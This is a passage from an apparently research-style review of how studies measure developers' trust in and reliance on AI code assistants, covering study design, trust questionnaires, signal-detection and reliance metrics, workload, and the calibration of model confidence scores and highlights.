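With five wrong functions per person and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8. The study then needs about 305 judgements per condition, which takes 61 people, or 122 people to compare two conditions. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. If it were 0.4, each condition would need about 88 people.

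The same formulas show what smaller between-subjects studies can achieve, again with five wrong functions per person:

| People per condition | Chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% | Rise from 50% that the study has an 80% chance of detecting |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17% | to 88% |
| 15 | 28% | to 79% |
| 35 | 56% | to 70% |
| 61 | 80% | to 65% |

With 15 people per condition, the observed difference must reach about 21 percentage points to be significant. A study of this size would therefore usually miss a true 15-point improvement, which most teams would be glad to have, so a nonsignificant result is weak evidence about whether the signal works. A study that does detect the improvement will overestimate it, because an observed difference of 15 points would not be significant.

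Within-subjects studies need fewer judgements, about 136 per condition in this example, because differences in people's general strictness cancel out. If each person judges five wrong functions with the signal and five without, 27 people are enough, provided that the signal affects everyone in much the same way. But if the study also includes as many correct functions as wrong ones, each person has to judge 20, and Kaufman and Murali found in a small trial that people began to lose attention after ten. With ten functions per person, five of them wrong, each condition gets an average of 2.5 wrong functions per person, so the study needs about 54 people. A study designed like Gao and colleagues' experiment, which used three conditions and nine pull requests, five of them rejected by the project, would need about 80.

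Studies of 15 to 35 people can detect very large effects, and sometimes moderate ones if each person judges a lot of code. Many software experiments are this size. The median in Frattini and colleagues' review was 21 participants. The reason is often practical. For example, Vasconcelos and colleagues stopped at 30 participants because of interviewer time and payments.

Collecting more judgements from each person only partly makes up for having fewer people. Miller (2023), in *How Many Participants?*, simulated experiments with a fixed total number of trials and found that many people with few trials each usually gave more statistical power than few people with many trials each. The data came from reaction-time studies, so the result may not apply exactly to code. The number of different functions matters too, and *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* shows how to plan the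 numbers of people and items together. Butler and colleagues had 447 reviewers but four snippets, so adding reviewers would not have shown how people respond to other snippets.

### Who takes part, and in what task

Students are easy to recruit and were the largest group in the experiments that Frattini and colleagues reviewed. Whether they can stand in for professionals depends on the signal being tested. Butler and colleagues suggest that working engineers pay more attention to an author's job title than students do, because they are used to a company hierarchy. The difference between the groups may matter less for small, self-contained problems. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, two thirds of the participants were professional developers, and programming experience did not predict accuracy.

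Professional developers are harder to recruit. Jost and colleagues invited 2,138 freelancers and ended up with 159 usable participants. Butler and colleagues recruited from a single large technology company, as did Vasconcelos and colleagues for their highlighting study. Online panels are quicker, but the one Gao and colleagues used screened people on self-reported information, and fewer than half of the participants named a software development job.

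The tasks differ from normal work in ways that could change how people use a signal. Gao and colleagues chose pull requests with fewer than 55 changed lines from a collection of textbook algorithms. Their participants didn't own the code and faced no consequences if it failed. After some people rushed through a trial run, the researchers required a written reason for every decision, which may have made participants think more carefully than a busy reviewer would. Vasconcelos and colleagues allowed ten minutes per task, and 70% of participants without highlights ran out of time. Such a limit can hide differences in speed and accuracy.

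Many experiments also restrict how people can check the code. In the survey by Latif and colleagues, 73.3% of developers said they check AI-generated code by running it and looking at the output, 66.4% by tracing the logic mentally and 26.7% by using unit tests. Participants who can only read the code have fewer alternatives to a written explanation than they would at work.

Usage logs avoid the artificial setting because they record real decisions over months, with real consequences. But they show only whether a developer accepted a suggestion, not whether it was right, and researchers can't hold the code constant. Butler and colleagues discuss this problem in connection with an analysis of over two million code reviews at Google. If reviewers object less to senior engineers' work, the records can't fully show how much of the difference is due to better code and how much to more lenient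 reviewing. Similarly, developers may accept code with a high confidence score more often because of the score, or because the code is better and they can see that for themselves. A company could separate these two effects by hiding the score from a random selection of developers and later auditing a sample of what each group accepted.

### How the evidence ages

Most of the signals and code in these experiments came from models released between 2022 and 2024, even in recent papers. Vasconcelos and colleagues took their completions from OpenAI's Codex in June 2022. Kaufman and Murali's 2026 paper uses assertions and comments from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Gao and colleagues' 2026 paper uses reviews from GPT-4o.

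Newer models make fewer simple mistakes, and the remaining ones can be harder to see. One of the Codex completions used `end` as a keyword, which Python does not have, so the program would not start and a developer would discover the error without a highlight. The faulty code in `open_safe`, however, runs and looks sensible. If most remaining errors are of this second kind, developers will catch fewer of them unaided, and an accurate signal could be more useful than it was in the older studies. But the tool may also miss the faults that developers overlook.

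Rarer errors also change what developers expect. A developer who has accepted a hundred good suggestions in a row has less reason to read the next one, or the warning beside it. An experiment in which half of the code is wrong cannot reproduce that habit, but if only 2% were wrong, each participant would need to review 250 functions to encounter five faults.

Kaufman and Murali argue that their results should still hold for newer models because they studied human understanding. This is reasonable for how people read an assertion and compare it with a description, but less convincing for the exact rate at which people miss errors, which depends on what the errors are. Repeating the older experiments with code from current models would show how much of the original result came from the participants and how much from the model.

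## How trust and over-reliance are measured

Studies of AI tools use the word "trust" for three different things: what people say about a tool, what they do with its output, and whether what they do is right. These measures can give different results for the same decision. For example, a developer with a deadline might say that they distrust their assistant, accept `open_safe` anyway, and be wrong to do so. A questionnaire would record low trust, and a usage log would record an acceptance. Researchers can identify the over-reliance only by comparing the decision with the ground truth.

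### What people say

Researchers usually define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. They can't observe an attitude directly, so most studies measure trust with a questionnaire.

The most common trust questionnaire is the Jian scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. Studies of AI explanations also use the Hoffman scale, or TXAI, from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). Gao and colleagues, for example, used the Hoffman scale in their experiment on code reviews with explanations.

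| | Jian scale | Hoffman scale (TXAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 12 statements, rated from 1 to 7 | 8 statements, rated from 1 to 5 |
| Sample statements of trust | "The system is dependable"; "I can trust the system" | "I feel that it works well"; "I can count on it to be correct all the time" |
| Sample statements of distrust | "The system is deceptive"; "I am wary of the system" | "I am wary of the [tool]" |

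Many researchers reverse the scores on the Jian scale's five distrust statements and average all twelve into one number. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is sound by showing 1,485 people in the United States two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The AI worked well in one video and failed conspicuously in the other. The failing chatbot, for instance, gave 50 as a bigger number than 5,000.

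Scharowski and colleagues advise against combining trust and distrust into a single score. A single score, which treats distrust as the opposite of trust, fitted the answers badly on every index they relied on. Separate scores fitted better, although one index was still outside the recommended range. The researchers concede that this difference may arise only because people respond differently to negatively worded statements.

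Measuring trust and distrust separately is useful for coding tools because a combined score could put two different kinds of developer in the middle of the scale. A developer who has never used an assistant may have little trust or distrust in it, while one who has used it for a year may trust it with routine code but distrust it with file permissions.

The Jian scale distinguished the working chatbot from the failing one, with average trust scores of 4.6 and 2.0 out of 7. But the failing chatbot made obvious errors, such as saying that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The experiment doesn't show whether trust scores would also fall after people had used an assistant that writes functions like `open_safe`, where the errors are harder to spot.

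Support for the Hoffman scale originally came from its overlap with older questionnaires. Researchers who later tested it found that it worked well after they removed one statement. Some of its wording is awkward for a fallible tool. A developer with calibrated trust should *disagree* that they can count on the tool to be correct all the time, so a higher score is not always better. *Metrics for Explainable AI* also recommends asking people only after they have had considerable experience with the tool, and repeating the questions during a study to see how trust develops. A half-hour experiment with a single questionnaire at the end follows neither recommendation.

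### What people do

Behaviour is easier to observe than trust. Researchers measure how often people accept code, how much they edit it, how long they look at it and how often they follow a recommendation.

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) lists three common ways of measuring programmers' trust: surveys, interviews or written answers, and acceptance rates. The study uses only the first two because it treats acceptance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude. Acceptance is also hard to count when programmers get code from a chat window, because they may copy part of an answer and rewrite the rest.

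Edits and time spent are also ambiguous measures. A developer may rename a variable in `open_safe` and leave the fault in place. A developer who spends two minutes on the function may be tracing it carefully or searching for the documentation.

People's self-reported reliance on an AI only moderately predicts their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendations, which means the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A questionnaire therefore can't replace a record of decisions. Decisions alone don't reveal trust either, because people sometimes follow advice they don't trust when they have nothing better.

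Neither ratings nor behaviour alone can show over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their minds after its advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right. Sixteen experiments reported the accuracy of final decisions, which compares those decisions with the correct answers but can still mislead.

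### Accuracy, false acceptance and discrimination

Suppose a study collects decisions on 200 snippets, of which 160 are right and 40 are wrong. One group sees only the code, and a second also sees a green "Looks good" label beside every snippet. Because the label is always the same, it gives no information about which snippets are wrong. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

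| | No signal | "Looks good" label |
|---|---|---|
| Right snippets accepted, of 160 | 128 (80%) | 144 (90%) |
| Wrong snippets accepted, of 40 | 20 (50%) | 27 (67.5%) |
| All snippets accepted, of 200 | 148 (74%) | 171 (85.5%) |
| Correct decisions, of 200 | 148 (74%) | 157 (78.5%) |

*Accuracy* is the share of all decisions that are correct, counting both right code accepted and wrong code rejected. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong code that people accept. The label raises accuracy from 74% to 78.5%, but it also raises the false acceptance rate from 50% to 67.5%, so reporting accuracy alone would make the label look successful. With the label, people accept 16 more right snippets and 7 more wrong ones, and accuracy improves because right snippets are four times as common.

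Someone who accepted all 200 snippets without reading them would score 80%, better than either group. With the same acceptance rates but 100 correct and 100 incorrect snippets, accuracy would *fall* from 65% to about 61%. Accuracy therefore depends on the mix of correct and incorrect snippets the researchers chose, as well as on the participants.

*Agreement* is also a poor measure of the label's influence, because people often make the decision it suggests without seeing it. People who saw the label made that decision 85.5% of the time, compared with 74% for people who never saw it.

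Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the ability to tell right from wrong code from a general readiness to accept. It assumes that each snippet gives the reader some impression of correctness, which is stronger on average for right code, and that the reader accepts whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. *Discrimination*, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong code make:

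*d′* = *z*(acceptance rate for right code) − *z*(acceptance rate for wrong code).

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(50%) = 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A *d′* of 0 means that people accept wrong code as often as right code. The *acceptance bias*, written *c*, describes where they set the threshold:

*c* = −½ × [*z*(acceptance rate for right code) + *z*(acceptance rate for wrong code)].

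A *c* of 0 means that people are as likely to accept a wrong snippet as to reject a right one. Negative values mean that they lean towards accepting. For the two groups,

- no signal: *d′* = 0.84 − 0.00 = 0.84 and *c* = −0.42
- with the label: *d′* = 1.28 − 0.45 = 0.83 and *c* = −0.87.

Discrimination has barely changed. The label has made people readier to accept code and no better at judging it.

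Accepting code readily isn't necessarily a mistake when most of it is right. The label prevents 16 wrongful rejections and adds 7 wrongful acceptances, so it does more harm than good if accepting a wrong snippet is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, as is surely the case for a security function.

The same formulas help to explain Kaufman and Murali's results, in which programmers judged 74% of correct assertions correctly but only 49% of incorrect ones. The pooled figures give a *d′* of about 0.62 and a *c* of about −0.33. With the same discrimination and no bias, the programmers would have judged about 62% of each kind correctly. Their tendency to accept assertions therefore explains why they did worse on incorrect ones, but their discrimination was also weak.

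Estimating *d′* precisely takes a lot of data. If the 200 decisions in each group were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in *d′* would run from about −0.67 to +0.64, so the study could not distinguish a worthless label from one that greatly improved people's judgement. Most of this uncertainty comes from having only 40 wrong snippets. The formula also gives no finite value for someone who accepts every wrong snippet, because *z*(100%) is infinite. To avoid this, researchers can add half an acceptance and half a rejection to each person's counts, or use a mixed-effects model to estimate *d′* for everyone at once.

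*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment on AI advice in which explanations raised "appropriate reliance", which combines following right advice with overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that explanations made people better at telling right advice from wrong.

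### Switching to good advice and resisting bad advice

Some signals recommend a decision, such as a verdict that `open_safe` is incorrect. Researchers may then want to know whether the advice changed the developer's mind. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two ratios for measuring this, and about half of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review use them.

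*Relative AI reliance* covers cases in which a person is wrong at first and then receives right advice. It is the share of these cases in which the person switches to the right answer:

RAIR = (wrong at first, right advice, right at the end) / (wrong at first, right advice).

*Relative self-reliance* covers cases in which a person is right at first and then receives wrong advice. It is the share in which the person keeps the right answer:

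RSR = (right at first, wrong advice, right at the end) / (right at first, wrong advice).

The first ratio rises when a developer who thinks the flawed `open_safe` is fine reads an accurate critique and then rejects the function. The second rises when a developer who thinks the repaired version is fine ignores a false alarm. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases in which the advice repeats the person's first judgement, because the advice can't be shown to have changed anything. If a developer already thinks the flawed function is fine and accepts it after a tool agrees, the acceptance would be over-reliance under a simple count of wrong decisions, but it doesn't enter either ratio.

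Both ratios therefore require developers to judge the code before they see the advice. Suppose that 100 developers see the flawed function with an accurate alarm, and 70 reject the function. These final decisions alone don't determine RAIR. If all 70 would have rejected the function without the alarm, and the other 30 ignored the alarm, RAIR is 0%. If only 40 would have rejected the function without it, and 30 of the other 60 changed their minds after seeing the alarm, RAIR is 50%.

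A control group without the alarm would help tell the two cases apart, because it would reject about 70% of the flawed functions in one and 40% in the other. But comparing the groups shows only the net change. If a signal leads ten people to the right answer and ten others away from it, the two groups will have the same accuracy.

Asking for a first judgement makes people study the code before they see the signal, whereas in a real editor both usually appear together. This may reduce the over-reliance that the measurement is meant to detect. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they accept an AI's answer, among the interventions that improved reliance. A first judgement may also make people stubborn, since they have already committed to an answer. Of the 22 studies in the review, 20 asked for a first judgement.

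Schemmer and colleagues tried the ratios in an experiment with 200 people, who decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged a review, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answer. Half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. The researchers chose 16 reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlights |
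|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice (RAIR) | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust in the AI, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The rise in RAIR was just significant (*p* = 0.05), while the small fall in RSR was not. Trust scores hardly moved, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected any change in behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlights reduced under-reliance, and not only by making people follow the AI more often, since that would also have lowered RSR significantly.

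That last step is too strong, because the reported test doesn't rule out a fall in RSR of about 10 percentage points, as large as the rise in RAIR. The high RSR also doesn't show skill at judging advice, since anyone who rarely changes their mind will have a high RSR and a low RAIR. People who saw only the verdict kept 71.9% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, so they gave up 28.1%, and they switched to right advice 29.6% of the time. They changed their minds about equally often whether the advice was right or wrong.

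For this reason, the two ratios have to be read together, like the two acceptance rates in the formula for *d′*. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations that only pointed to important features, but a lower RSR than no explanation. Reporting only RAIR would have made the examples look like an improvement.

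### Confidence in one's own judgement

Developers also judge how sure they are, which affects what they do next. A developer who has doubts about `open_safe` can run another test or ask a colleague, while one who is certain will merge it.

To measure this, researchers ask for a confidence rating after each decision and compare it with the ground truth. If people state their confidence as a probability, the simplest measure is

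overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of decisions that are correct.

If the group without a signal in the earlier example were 85% confident on average, its overconfidence would be 85 − 74 = 11 percentage points. This subtraction doesn't work for ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, because a rating of 4 doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right.

The average also doesn't show whether developers can tell which of their decisions are likely to be wrong. A developer who is right 74% of the time and reports 74% confidence in every decision is not overconfident on average, but the ratings can't be used to choose which decisions to check again. Comparing confidence in correct decisions with confidence in incorrect ones reveals this problem, and it works on any rating scale. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study were about equally confident on correct and incorrect assertions, so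 they seem not to have noticed when the task became harder for them.

A signal can change people's confidence without improving their judgement. Passi and colleagues cite a study in which background information made people more confident in their own answers even when the information was wrong.

### Workload

If signals help mainly by making checks easier, as Fok and Weld argue, researchers should also measure effort. Time is one measure, but a developer can work harder without taking longer. The usual alternative is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire in which people rate factors such as mental demand, effort and frustration after a task. With the Single Ease Question, they rate only how easy the task was.

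*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings like these with a measure taken during the work. Twenty computer science students, whom the researchers class as novices, each read six pieces of Java code, about 30 to 70 lines long. For three of the pieces, they could ask Google's Gemini chatbot about the code. They then answered four questions about each piece without the chatbot.

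While students read and answered questions, a small motor on their arm or shoulder vibrated every three to five seconds, and they pressed a button in response. People respond more slowly when their main task takes up more of their attention. The researchers left out the periods when students were typing, because typing interferes with pressing the button.

| | Effect of access to the chatbot |
|---|---|
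| Reaction time overall | 11.2% slower |
| Reaction time while reading | 12.7% slower |
| Reaction time during the questions | 6.9% slower |
| NASA-TLX rating | No significant change (*p* = 0.18) |
| Single Ease Question | No significant change (*p* = 0.16) |
| Average score on the questions, out of 4 | 3.22 with the chatbot, 3.23 without |

White and colleagues conclude that the students did not notice the extra effort. They may be right, but the questionnaires were much less likely to detect a change than the reaction times, because each questionnaire produced only about 120 ratings, while the reaction-time analysis used 8,048 button presses. The students also filled in the questionnaires after answering questions about the code, so their ratings may partly describe answering the questions rather than reading the code. The ratings show no clear difference in how easy the work felt with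 and without the chatbot, although the paper's title suggests that it felt easier with the chatbot.

It is also unclear what the extra effort consisted of. The chatbot ran on a second screen, so some of the delay may come from dividing attention between the two screens. Some students said they compared its explanation with their own reading of the code, which is a good use of effort, but about a quarter relied on the explanation instead of the code. Students already gave so many correct answers without help that the experiment had little chance of showing whether the chatbot improved understanding.

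Using a chatbot also takes more effort than reading a score or a highlight. Still, the method would suit experiments on quality signals, particularly those said to save effort. A lower workload is an improvement only if developers can still tell good code from bad, because they can also reduce their workload by not reading the code.

### Does calibrated trust mean appropriate reliance?

Calibrated trust concerns what people believe about a system, and appropriate reliance concerns what they do. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that researchers measure the two in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow an AI's predictions. In a typical test of trust calibration, researchers vary the AI's reliability and check whether people's reliance on it changes to match.

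The problem is visible in a system called CRiDiT. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built it to monitor trust while people use a chatbot. It computes

trust gap = estimated human trust − estimated trustworthiness of the system,

with both estimates between 0 and 1. If the gap exceeds a set threshold, CRiDiT reports over-trust. If it falls equally far below zero, CRiDiT reports under-trust. The estimate of human trust combines people's ratings with whether they accept the chatbot's answers, but acceptance has an effective weight of 84.5%. So the "trust" in the formula is mostly behaviour. The estimate for the system depends on an observer's judgements about each interaction and does not measure the quality of the answers. After logging 144 steps of use, Ding and colleagues themselves concluded that a comparison of two such numbers is a poor basis for calibration, and that a future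 version should work from the underlying evidence.

Even with perfect estimates, a gap of this kind can miss serious over-reliance. In the 200-snippet example, 80% of the code is right, and acceptance can serve as a simple stand-in for trust. People accept 74% of the code without the label and 85.5% with it, so the gap goes from −0.06 to +0.055. With a threshold of 0.1, both groups count as well calibrated, although the group without the label accepts half of the wrong code and the group with it accepts two thirds.

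Benk and Sokol's larger objection is that trust calibration suits only what decision theorists call *small-world* problems, in which the options and possible outcomes are known. Their example of a *large-world* problem is a hiker at a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI correctly identifies the shorter path, but the hiker who takes it finds no shelter, slips on the wet ground and is injured. The reliance was appropriate by the usual measures, because the advice was right and the hiker followed it. But the hiker may have needed to ask about shelter, or whether to turn back, and measuring trust in the answer doesn't show that.

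Benk and Sokol accept that trust calibration is useful when a problem is well defined, and much of the work on generated code comes close to that because it involves deciding whether a function meets a written specification. Researchers can also measure trust calibration separately from the decisions people make. To measure calibration, they can ask people, before showing them any code, how many of the next 20 snippets they expect to be right, and compare the answer with the true number. They can then record each decision and compute *d′* or the reliance ratios. A developer who correctly expects 16 of the 20 to be right, but cannot tell which 16, has perfectly calibrated trust and a *d′* of 0.

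Fok and Weld distinguish two ways of measuring appropriate reliance, a refinement that Passi and colleagues recommend for generative AI. Under an *outcome-graded* measure, reliance is appropriate if the AI's output turns out to be right. Under a *strategy-graded* measure, it is appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person. For example, if an AI is right 99.999% of the time and an unsure person is right 60% of the time, accepting the AI's answer is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. To use a strategy-graded measure, researchers need to know how accurate both the AI and the person usually are on the kind of code being judged.

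These replies work less well for whole pull requests, because a reviewer also has to decide whether the project needs the change, whether it will be easy to maintain and which risks matter. Project maintainers don't always answer these questions consistently. When experts can reasonably disagree about the right answer, *d′* and the reliance ratios measure how closely participants match the judgement of whoever set the standard.

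## Whether confidence scores and highlights point to real errors

A confidence score can help developers choose which code to check only if it tends to be lower for wrong code than for correct code. A highlight helps only if it marks the part that needs changing. Developers say they want both. Many tools compute them from the probabilities a language model assigns as it writes, which measure how predictable the code is and can be high even when the code is wrong.

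### From token probabilities to a score

A language model writes code in *tokens*, which are words, symbols or fragments of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. A common confidence score for a piece of code is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the *k* tokens it picked:

confidence = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ)^(1/*k*).

Suppose the model writes five tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.98, 0.40, 0.97 and 0.99. Their product is 0.373, and the fifth root of that is 0.82, so a tool could show "82%". Without the root, long pieces of code would nearly always get tiny scores.

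The uncertain token in this example may not be an error. If it is the parameter name `path` in `open_safe`, its probability may be low because `filename` and `file_path` would work just as well. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that names usually have many acceptable alternatives, which split the probability, and that the same happens when there are several correct ways to write a function. In *HILDE*, Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) describe the opposite problem, in which models often give high probabilities to popular library functions that are a poor choice for the task. A model trained on thousands of programs that check a path with `startswith` may give that token a probability of 0.97. A tool that shades uncertain tokens would then mark the harmless name but not the insecure `startswith` check.

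Averaging also hides errors. If 200 tokens each have a probability of 0.99, the score is 0.990. If one of them drops to 0.10, the score falls only to 0.979.

### How to grade a score

Researchers evaluate confidence scores by comparing them with how often the code is correct. For example, suppose a tool gives five functions a score of 90% and another five a score of 70%. If four functions in the first group and two in the second are correct, the tool is overconfident about both groups, because the actual rates are 80% and 40%.

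*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the scores into bins and averages the gap between the score and the share of right code, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (size of bin / *N*) × |share right in bin − average score in bin|.

Here it is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.7| = 0.20. The *Brier score* is the average squared error of the individual predictions, where the outcome *y* is 1 for right code and 0 for wrong code:

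Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)².

Low values are better for both. But a tool can get a low Brier score without any insight if nearly all the code is right, or nearly all of it is wrong. Researchers therefore compare it with a lazy forecast that gives every function the overall share of right code, *r*. This is the *Brier skill score*:

skill = 1 − Brier score / [*r* × (1 − *r*)].

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the lazy forecast, and negative values are worse.

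*Platt scaling* is a standard repair for miscalibrated scores. It passes the raw score *s* through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers:

rescaled score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*)).

With *a* = 8.96 and *b* = −6.68, the curve turns 90% into 80% and 70% into 40%, which matches the outcomes in the example. A real tool would have to fit *a* and *b* on old code, and those values might not suit new code.

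| Score for the ten functions | ECE | Brier score | Skill | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw: 90% or 70% | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Rescaled: 80% or 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| 60% for every function | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |

The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct function scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Platt scaling with a positive *a* can make the percentages better match how often the functions are correct, but it doesn't change this probability because it keeps the scores in the same order.

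The scores in the bottom row are perfectly calibrated but don't help a developer decide which function to read. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, warn that Platt scaling can push real scores towards this state, which they call "bucket collapse". A low calibration error therefore means little unless the skill score is reported with it.

### Wrong code that the model is sure of

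Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested whether 17 measures of uncertainty could separate correct programs from incorrect ones. They had four open models write Python programs and ran the programs against tests. The measures were based on token probabilities, disagreement between several attempts at the same task, or a model's judgment of the result. On two sets of short programming problems, no measure reached an AUC above 0.70 for any model, and the best measure varied by model and problem set.

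Average token confidence hardly differed between right and wrong programs. On one of the sets of short problems, the gap was roughly 0.01 for each model. On BigCodeBench, a harder set of tasks that use many software libraries, two of the models had higher average confidence on wrong programs than on right ones (0.956 versus 0.943 for CodeLlama). Using only the least confident tenth of the tokens in each program did not fix this.

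Rathnasuriya and Yang also tested a policy of accepting only the code with the highest confidence scores. This worked quite well for CodeLlama on introductory problems, where it passed 46% of all tasks but 66% of the tenth with the highest scores. On BigCodeBench, the policy failed for both CodeLlama and a second model, Qwen. None of either model's roughly 114 highest-scoring programs passed, although a random selection of that size would have contained about seven correct programs from CodeLlama and nine from Qwen.

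Platt scaling reduced CodeLlama's Brier score on BigCodeBench from 0.856 to 0.061, but the skill score was only 0.001. Giving every program a confidence of 7%, which is about how often CodeLlama's code was correct, would have scored practically as well.

The models in this study have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Rathnasuriya and Yang leave open whether larger commercial models behave the same way. One of their comparisons suggests that better training won't automatically solve the problem. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, OpenCoder's average confidence in its wrong programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92, but confidence did not clearly get better or worse at separating wrong programs from right ones. A second model's confidence in its wrong programs also rose, though its scores became somewhat more informative. Tool makers would have to test their scores again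 after each model update.

Weak scores can also cause harm when software acts on them without human review. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) tested systems that rewrite code whenever the model's uncertainty appears high, and reports that weak uncertainty signals were "actively harmful" when they were the only trigger for a correction.

### Scores and acceptance in real editors

Researchers can compare a confidence score with whether the code passes tests. A company that makes code editors can also compare it with whether developers accept the code. Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, did this with 24.8 million code completions from JetBrains editors on about 760,000 devices in the first half of 2025. Developers accepted 26% of the completions.

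The researchers calibrated the raw score, a geometric mean, with Platt scaling. They first tried one scaling for all developers, then a separate one for each developer, which they kept updating based on that developer's choices.

| Score | ECE | Skill at predicting acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.301 | −0.558 |
| One scaling for everybody | 0.092 | −0.015 |
| A scaling for each developer | 0.066 | 0.020 |
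| A scaling for each developer on each project | 0.068 | 0.013 |

Applying the same scaling to everyone brought the percentages much closer to actual acceptance rates, but it still did slightly worse than predicting 26% every time. Personal scaling did a little better, with a skill of 0.020, meaning its squared error was 2% smaller than that of a running average of acceptance. The gain was larger for the most active developers (0.024) than for the least active (0.009). Scaling by project made predictions worse for people with little history on a project (−0.040). Results varied widely across developers (standard deviation 0.107), so many probably got no benefit or worse predictions.

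As Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge, these numbers measure acceptance, not correctness. A score could be a decent guide to correctness and still predict acceptance badly, because people turn down working code for many reasons. A score that predicted acceptance well would also reflect the errors each developer tends to miss. If someone regularly accepts path checks like the one in `open_safe`, personal scaling will give such checks high scores.

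The same paper also contains a design study, which provides weaker evidence than its summary suggests for a clear preference for coloured indicators over numbers. Three designers proposed ideas, and five developers discussed them in interviews, where they consistently favoured explanations over numeric scores. The researchers then showed 153 developers two mock-ups that both used colour, so this comparison did not test colour against numbers. One mock-up put a coloured marker beside an autocompletion, and the other shaded doubtful lines in a longer piece of generated code. The shaded lines were the choice of 51.4% of developers, while 37.2% preferred the marker and 11.5% wanted neither. Both designs had a median usefulness rating of 3 out of 5.

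As with Wang and colleagues' mock-ups, participants didn't have to judge any code, so even a unanimous preference for colour would not be evidence that it improves judgement. A yellow line is easier to take in than "63%", but it doesn't help if the underlying score can't predict which code is wrong.

### What people do with a miscalibrated score

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the calibration of an AI's confidence scores affects how much its advice helps people. The 184 participants solved logic puzzles, not coding tasks, with advice from an AI. When the AI's confidence was well calibrated, its advice raised their accuracy by 20%. When it was miscalibrated, the gain was 2%, which could be due to chance. People tended to follow confident advice even when it was wrong and to reject correct advice that came with low confidence, so miscalibrated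 scores led to both over-reliance and under-reliance.

People can't easily tell when an AI is overconfident. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), an earlier experiment on AI advice, only 26% of those who worked with an overconfident AI recognised the problem. This group's rate of misuse was 41%, compared with 28% for people whose AI was well calibrated, but stated trust in the AI did not differ significantly between the groups. People with the overconfident AI also took its advice more often in general (70% against 57%), so some of the extra misuse may come from a greater readiness to agree.

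Both experiments suggest that people respond to scores, which they must do for scores to be useful. It would be a mistake to apply the 20% to programming, because the researchers could control the scores that came with the puzzles. People who build coding tools have to start from scores like those in Rathnasuriya and Yang's study, which were easy to calibrate but, once calibrated, gave developers almost nothing to act on.

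### Highlights from something close to an answer key

Highlights are harder to get right than an overall score because they have to mark the right part of the code. Vasconcelos and colleagues compared two ways of choosing what to highlight. Each of the 30 programmers repaired three faulty Codex completions: one without highlights, one with highlights on the tokens to which Codex had assigned the lowest probability, and one with highlights on the tokens that people were most likely to edit. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks and which task came with which highlights. Participants could run their code and the supplied tests as often as they liked.

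The low-probability highlights covered every token with a probability below 0.694. They often fell on words that begin a new piece of code, such as `class`, `if` and `return`, and on names and comments that contained no error. In one task they missed a wrong function name and several words that aren't valid Python.

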